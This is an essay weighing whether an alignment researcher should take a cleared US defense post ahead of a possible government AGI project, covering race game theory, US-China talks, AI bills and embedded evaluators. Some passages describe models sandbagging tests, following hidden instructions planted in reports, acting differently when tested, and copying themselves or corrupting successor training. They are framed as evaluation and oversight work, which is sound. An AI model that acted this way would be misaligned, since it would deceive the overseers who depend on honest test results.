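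**Loss of control.** Superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if the AI improved very quickly, because rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. But faster improvement would also leave less time to work out how to control it.

The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own government, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States instead of protecting it.

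Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, shown here with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, then holding back is worth 10p to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, inspections could be far from perfect and still make holding back the better choice.

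The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 that the model assigns to a country that races alone. If American leaders thought that outcome was worth 9, they would need to be more than 50% sure that China would not race before holding back themselves. At anything above 10, they would race no matter how much they trusted China, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A president who believed that American scientists could easily control a superintelligence might well set the payoff that high. The result therefore depends partly on how hard leaders think alignment is, and alignment researchers can publish evidence on that without joining a security agency.

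Katzke and Futerman may also be too optimistic about inspections. They argue that a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which satellites could see and inspectors could distinguish from civilian ones. But companies train frontier models for commercial products, so an inspector might struggle to tell which training run was part of a superintelligence project. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites.

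Others have since made related arguments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

These arguments weaken the claim that a race is inevitable, but they don't show that one is unlikely, because governments sometimes do foolish things. Joan could fully agree with *The Manhattan Trap* and still prepare for a race. If she does, she should be able to explain why shifting some of that effort to preventing one wouldn't do more good.

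### Secrecy and the nuclear comparison

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI companies to create the secrecy themselves. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he predicts that a company that builds AGI will hide it for months because it fears a public backlash and its competitors. He expects its leaders to tell the White House, partly because the president could otherwise shut the company down if an employee revealed the secret. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

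Kokotajlo expects the White House to bring in few outside experts, because each one could leak. This supports placing experts early, since people who already had the president's trust might be the only independent specialists he would listen to. But Kokotajlo would rather prevent the secrecy. He wants companies to publish what their best internal models can do, explain why they think the models are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. Adding 20 early recruits to a group of 40 would make it 1.5 times as large, whereas Kokotajlo thinks such openness would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem.

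Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China would probably learn of a secret project even if the American public did not. If he is right, a few more cleared experts in Washington would hardly affect China's speed. But publishing a company's results, as he proposes, would show its competitors which research was worth copying.

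Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the comparison to nuclear weapons has become the dominant analogy for AI. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She finds the comparison useful for showing the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president who can order a nuclear strike or a chief executive who can release a model. Overall, though, she thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI. CNAS's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) objects that AI has no clear endpoint like building a bomb or landing on the moon.

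The case for early placement relies on the nuclear comparison more than its supporters may notice. In that comparison, the project has a clear start date, after which outsiders can no longer join. If the government's role instead keeps growing through reviews, contracts and export controls, as it did in 2026, there may never be such a cutoff. Starting early would then be less urgent, even if the government eventually had a great deal of control.

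### Did warnings bring the government in?

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames people who warn about AI for the government's growing role. He called AI "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe that supposedly requires government intervention, and said there was very little evidence for it, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. He also thinks Amodei and Altman made public ownership popular by predicting huge job losses. Gizmodo (2026) quotes him as saying the two had begun to walk back those claims, but that "the damage to public trust is done".

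If Sacks is right, AI safety experts could bring about a government project just by what they already do in public, and early placement would add to a larger problem. The timing of the government's moves gives his theory only limited support. Experts had been warning about AI for years when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model made officials reconsider. Trump then issued his June order, which *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes as a sharp change of direction.

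The model's abilities explain that change better than the warnings do. Even Sacks described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because Anthropic built the model and also warned about its dangers, and earlier warnings may have helped officials understand what they were seeing. But officials acted on the risk of hacking, which they could test, and did much less about hidden goals, which alignment researchers had warned about for longer.

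Sacks has a better case on ownership. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that Senator Sanders's proposal to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies appealed to voters who feared for their jobs, and that Trump hinted he liked the idea of public stakes. But public shares in OpenAI would not be a secret AGI project, and the chief executives' predictions about jobs had little to do with alignment.

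A third explanation is political. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), the technology analyst Adam Thierer says the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic". This fits the export controls on Anthropic's models better than it fits the delay of OpenAI's models. It also fits the February dispute with the Department of War over Anthropic's limits on military use.

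The best reply to the claim that early placement hastens a project is that none of these explanations depends on alignment specialists in security posts. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*), and it had not waited for anyone like Joan before doing so.

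However, the events of 2026 show only that the government doesn't need safety recruits to intervene. Officials can delay a release with a phone call, but running an AGI project is a much larger step that requires a large expert staff, and a ready supply of recruits might make it look more feasible.

### One career and two hundred

A few people have sometimes made a large difference. Leo Szilard helped write the 1939 letter to President Roosevelt because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Germany considered a crash program but rejected it. Belfield and Ruhl (2022) argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have reduced the need for the Manhattan Project. They also report that Szilard and Einstein later called their involvement the greatest mistake of their lives.

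Leo Szilard's example shows that one expert can matter, but his influence came from persuading President Roosevelt that there was a race to build an atomic bomb, not from taking a government job. The equivalent today would be an alignment researcher who tells senators that China is close to AGI in order to get funding for safety work.

The AI safety movement has already had some influence of this kind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the Biden administration's 2022 controls on chip exports partly to a few officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a think tank) and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic risks, supported both the think tank and a fellowship that placed AI experts in Congress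 and federal agencies. In the same policy circles, the idea spread that whoever reached AGI first would gain lasting dominance.

Transformer, which gets most of its funding from the same foundation, gives companies a larger role in its account. Altman told intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would help China.

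The race story also continued after Biden's officials left. Several of Trump's AI advisers didn't believe that AGI was close, but they still talked about beating China, meaning selling American technology around the world. The story therefore didn't depend on safety-minded officials, though they helped spread it. Their main policy, restricting chips, is also quite different from a state-run project.

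A simple calculation shows how much harm of this kind a recruitment campaign could afford. Let q be the chance of a government project without the campaign, and Δ the amount by which the campaign raises it. Suppose such a project would be more dangerous than leaving AGI to the companies, and that the recruits would remove a fraction f of the extra danger. The campaign does more good than harm if

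(q + Δ)(1 − f) < q

If q is 70%, as Joan assumed, and 200 recruits would remove 5% of the danger, they can raise the chance of a project by up to 3.7 percentage points without doing net harm. If q is only 20%, the limit is about 1 point. Because the limit falls as a project becomes less likely, treating a project as certain makes the campaign look safer than it is.

Even if Joan's effect on the odds is tiny, the problem remains. If the campaign's harm is divided among 200 people, so is its benefit, and the balance between them stays the same. Her better defense is that the benefit would come from work like hers, whereas most of the harm would come from public claims about an inevitable race. If she takes the job without making those claims, she contributes to the benefit and very little to the harm.

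A foundation that paid for 200 such careers would also be responsible for the claims. It could advertise the jobs as work on testing military AI, which is useful whoever builds AGI, and avoid telling applicants or officials that a project is coming. It could also fund research on agreements with China, so that it wasn't preparing for only one future.

### Would a single project find it easier to stop?

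Some people in AI safety would welcome a government project. A company that discovers its model has hidden goals can stop its own work but not its competitors', so its best option may be to ask the government for help. A national project would already have the president's attention. It could halt American development by itself, guard its models well enough that China couldn't steal them during the pause, and negotiate an agreement. Its supporters also think that officials who have spent their careers preventing nuclear accidents are more cautious than technology executives.

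If they are right, making a project more likely would be a benefit, and the second complaint would fail. The argument is strongest if alignment is hard and the evidence of danger is clear. It is weaker if the evidence is ambiguous, because the few people Kokotajlo describes would have to interpret it without outside critics. It also depends on which officials are in charge, since the security agencies have employed both reckless and careful people.

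The events of September 2026 count against the idea. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown. Experts discussed the proposal in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Trump responded with a series of posts about winning, and Leavy (2026) applauded the response in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary, explains that an administration that treats American technological leadership as a national security matter can call any slowdown a strategic danger.

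This is close to what Sears would have predicted. The companies described a danger that everyone shared, while the president saw a danger from China and had more power than they did. Another president might have decided differently, and the companies may have been less willing to slow down than they sounded. But in this case, the people building AI proposed more caution than the president, who would control a government project.

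### Trump and Xi in the autumn

Within two weeks of those posts, Trump was negotiating about AI with China's president, Xi Jinping. At the White House on September 24, Xi called for safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments still agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

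The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with its next meeting due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, for the third time that year. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The United States had tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the meeting. The day after they met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military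 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

China's own plans are also evidence that a race isn't inevitable. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most detailed national AI strategy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 mentions only exploring "development paths" for general AI. The government had made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a state-led AGI project would probably require. Public documents can't rule out a secret program, but these are consistent with China mainly wanting AI to help its economy.

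American talk of a race may be making cooperation harder. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan began by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this had made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. In the terms of *The Manhattan Trap*, such statements lower each side's estimate of p.

The talks show that leaders who speak of winning can still negotiate, so people planning early placements shouldn't assume a race is certain. But the talks are weak evidence that the race will stop. None of the announced steps limits what either country can build, and a public promise commits either government to little compared with what it thinks is at stake. If the dialogue led to inspections of large data centers, Joan would have good reason to lower her 70% estimate. The agreement on military decisions gives her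 almost no reason to lower it, because both countries could keep a human in charge of every weapon and still race to build AGI.

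## What are these posts worth if no government project comes?

Without a government AGI project, a cleared post still has some value for its ordinary work, especially if that work is testing frontier models or checking the AI that the military buys. But an alignment researcher who could get such a post in late 2026 could probably do more good at an AI company or as an outside evaluator. The defense job is therefore the better choice for Joan only if a project is likely enough, and a short calculation shows roughly how likely it would have to be.

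### Work that needs doing anyway

The June executive order already created work for model testers with security clearances, because its benchmark of hacking abilities is secret. An alignment specialist could help detect when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which a hacking expert might miss. If officials accepted the low score, they would leave a dangerous model below the threshold for review. The specialist could train a copy of the model on a few examples of good answers and test it again. A model that has been holding back tends to improve much faster than one that lacks the skill.

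**The military's own purchases** need similar checks. Suppose a company wants to update a model that summarizes intelligence reports, and Memorandum 11 requires an official to approve the change. Joan could take 500 old reports, hide instructions in 50 of them telling the model to leave out a certain name, and run both versions on all 500. If the new version follows those instructions more often, the agency should keep the old one for now. Weapons need stricter checks. Defense Department policy requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use.

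AI companies also need help against foreign spies. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies were not keeping up with China's efforts to steal technology. Stopping spies is mostly a job for counterintelligence officers, but a spy could also tamper with training data so that the model secretly favored another country. Finding such a hidden loyalty is much like finding a hidden goal, so it is a task for someone like Joan.

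**Incident response** is newer. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the Super Intelligence Force's October demand for incident reports a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. According to Stan, the reporting system Emil Michael is designing should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Someone then has to decide which reports matter. After the visa applications, for example, Joan could have asked Anthropic to repeat the exercise with the practice form broken in ten different ways. If the model went looking for a real form in eight of them, the problem would be the model and not one badly designed test.

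Talks with China will need technical staff too. In 1958, American and Soviet scientists spent about seven weeks in Geneva working out how to detect secret nuclear tests, five years before their governments signed a partial test ban. A specialist with a security clearance could draft a definition of an AI incident for the new channel between Washington and Beijing and check it against intelligence about Chinese AI that a university professor could not see.

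Such jobs are a minority of AI work in the national security enterprise. Much of the rest is getting commercial software to run on government networks, and an alignment researcher has no particular advantage at that.

### The bills in Congress

A federal AI regulator would give alignment specialists another way to work on frontier models in government. Congress had not created one by early December 2026, but members had put forward three serious proposals. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the work to the Energy Department instead.

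| Bill | Who would test the models | Main powers | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval before a model's release | Just introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Revised version of a July bill |
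| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Mandatory testing before release | No vote yet |

The SAFE AI Act matters most here because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. In their November outline, they promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

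Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, also wants monitors inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he argued that the monitors should be truly independent and that only a law could make every company accept them. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill from Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, who wanted national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who backed the original bill, now leads a version that leaves stronger state laws in place.

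If the Hawley-Blumenthal bill passed, a job at a weapons laboratory would become much more useful to an alignment specialist, with or without a government project. The bill would require the most powerful AI developers to submit their models to the Energy Department before selling them (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). It would also have the department draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. A year later, the senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

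None of these bills can pass quickly. A new Congress begins in January 2027, and the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it in June 2027, government evaluators would start work around the end of 2028, just before the project that Joan expects.

CAISI would also have to grow. A testing requirement can bind companies only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute noted that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. CAISI would need to hire many people to do this testing, and Joan would be a good candidate.

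So would Owen, though, and he would know more about how companies train their models. The SAFE AI Act would create good government jobs but would not necessarily favor people who had taken a defense job. The MONITOR Act might even favor those who had stayed outside, since it relies on independent organizations.

### Would an AI company hire Joan afterward?

AI companies do hire from the security agencies, but mostly to protect themselves from spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a November Financial Times report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. A man who was twice the CIA's deputy director advises Anthropic.

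These examples show that a security career can lead to a frontier AI company, but they are weak evidence of whether Joan's would. The companies wanted people who knew how foreign spies operate or who had run large agencies, and two years of testing AI would give her neither kind of experience. None of the jobs in these examples involved alignment.

Her background would suit a few jobs well, such as the national security post that Apollo Research advertised. An evaluation group that worked with several agencies might also value her knowledge of how officials decide whether to trust a model. She could probably stay eligible for a clearance for about two years after leaving, which would help with jobs involving classified tests.

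Her technical reputation might suffer. If she discovered a new way to detect deception in a secret model, she could tell a future employer only that she had evaluated AI systems, while Owen could show three papers and the code.

A serious AI accident could open the kind of policy window 80,000 Hours tells people to prepare for, so a government post could be useful even without a government project. But 80,000 Hours also thought people could move from a company into government fairly easily. If moving the other way is harder for technical researchers, Joan keeps more options open by starting at the company.

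### What the post would cost her

**Publishing** is the most obvious loss. Joan could still write about alignment, but she would have to submit some of her work for government review. The government can enforce this rule even when a book contains no secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his profits.

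Most researchers would lose time this way, not money. A few weeks of review matter little for a memoir, but in AI research another team can publish the same result first in that time, or the model in the paper can become out of date. Some researchers would probably write less to avoid the review.

The clearance process would also use up research time. If Joan's clearance took the average time for contractors, she would spend eight of her 25 months before January 2029 on unclassified work.

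**Distance from frontier models** may be the larger loss for an alignment researcher. Owen can study a model while it is still in training and change how his company trains the next one. Joan would normally see a finished or nearly finished model, on terms the company had agreed to. She might have less computing power for experiments, and her agency might run last year's version on its secret network. After two years, her knowledge of how companies train models could be badly out of date.

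She would also earn much less. In 2025 Anthropic was advertising alignment research jobs at more than $300,000 excluding equity, roughly twice the top salary for the Fort Belvoir job. The loss is mainly hers, but it affects the comparison if she would have donated some of the money. An extra $75,000 a year in donations could pay a good part of a junior researcher's salary at a nonprofit.

The rules on later employment are awkward for anyone who buys AI for the government. If Joan managed a contract worth more than $10 million with Anthropic, she generally could not take a paid job there for a year afterward. She would also have to step aside from decisions about a company while discussing a job with it. After leaving, she could never represent an employer before the government on a specific contract or case she had worked on as an official, though she could usually help behind the scenes.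 Some former intelligence staff must wait 30 months before doing security work for a foreign government, which could complicate a move to Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A job created in 2026 gives safety specialists access to frontier models without making them employees of the company or the government. In October, Anthropic gave six evaluators from the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details.

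OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes giving each group an agreed area of work. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this kind of access matters. Outside groups used to test the final version of a model shortly before its release. By then the company might have been using the model for months, and a misaligned one could already have tried to start an unauthorized copy of itself or to corrupt the training of its successor. Testers who see only the model can't judge the company's monitoring or its response to warnings. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being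 tested.

An embedded evaluator can look for all of this, while Joan's agency could see little of it from outside. The evaluator can also tell the public what they find, which Joan usually couldn't do.

Demand for evaluators is growing fast. Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in the September accord to hire external auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, but all six companies will be looking for auditors at the same time. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

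Shortly after Anthropic first announced its plan in September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic socially, had too few staff, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. The October terms partly address these criticisms, because evaluators who can publish without permission can embarrass the company. But METR still lacks the authority of government bank examiners, because Anthropic can end its access and a bank can't send its examiners away.

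Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would fix that weakness, which is an argument for having safety specialists in government but a weak one for a secret defense post. Joan's agency would have no such authority over Anthropic in December 2026 either, only influence as a customer.

Joan could have one advantage over Owen for a job as an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Owen might have to give up millions of dollars to take the job, while Joan could start immediately. But someone at METR is just as independent and has more recent experience with frontier models.

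### At what chance of a project does the post break even?

The comparison depends on four numbers. Let the unit be the good that a capable alignment researcher does in one year at a frontier company, beyond what the person who would otherwise have had the job would have done. Then

- p is the chance that a government AGI project starts around January 2029
- G is what Joan gains, if it does, from already being inside rather than joining at launch
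- N is the value of her government work before then, with any harm subtracted, whether or not a project comes
- C is the value of the best alternative over the same period

Here p covers only the first premise of early placement. The others go into G. Taking the post is better if

N + p × G > C

so the break-even chance is (C − N) / G.

Joan has 25 months before January 2029. They would be worth about 2 units at the company, so C = 2. Suppose her eight months in government without a clearance are worth a fifth as much as company time, and the other 17 months three quarters as much. Then N is 0.13 + 1.06, or about 1.2.

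To estimate G, suppose that an early start is worth 10 units if it works, because she helps write the project's first safety rules. It works only if the project favors people who already have security clearances, she has real influence, and she keeps her aims. If the probabilities of these are 35%, 70% and 85%, the chance of all three is about 21%, so G is about 2. This assumes that she has chosen an agency whose experience the project would value.

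The break-even chance is then (2 − 1.2) / 2, or 40%. At Joan's own estimate of 70%, the post is worth 2.6 units, which is more than the company job. At 25%, it is worth 1.7 units, which is less.

Changing each input by a quarter gives:

| Input changed | Break-even chance if it is 25% lower | Break-even chance if it is 25% higher |
|---|---|---|
| C, the alternative | 15% | 65% |
| N, the post without a project | 55% | 25% |
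| G, the gain from being early | 53% | 32% |

The break-even chance is more sensitive to C than to the other inputs when each changes by the same proportion. If an embedded evaluator's job were worth 2.5 units instead of 2, the break-even chance would rise from 40% to 65%. A dull government job would have a similar effect. If Joan spent her time checking software that sorts satellite images, and N fell to 0.4, she would need an 80% chance of a project to break even.

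But G is by far the most uncertain. The 10 units for a successful early start are a guess, and 2 or 50 would be about as easy to defend. At 2, the post wouldn't break even if a project were certain. At 50, it would break even with about an 8% chance of a project. Anyone who thinks the first few months of an AGI project could decide whether it ends in disaster will find the post attractive at almost any p, while someone who expects officials to clear Owen in three weeks will put G near zero.

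The possibility of a regulator changes the result less than one might expect. If Joan thought there was a 20% chance of a law that would make her government experience worth one more unit, N would rise to 1.4 and the break-even chance would fall to 30%. If the law also raised the value of an outside evaluator's experience by the same amount, the break-even chance would stay at 40%.

The answer also differs a lot between people, mainly because their alternatives do. Joan has an offer from a frontier company. By contrast, consider an Army cyber officer who has taught herself alignment and whose best alternative is an ordinary software job worth 0.5 units. She would do better in the post even if she were sure no project would come.
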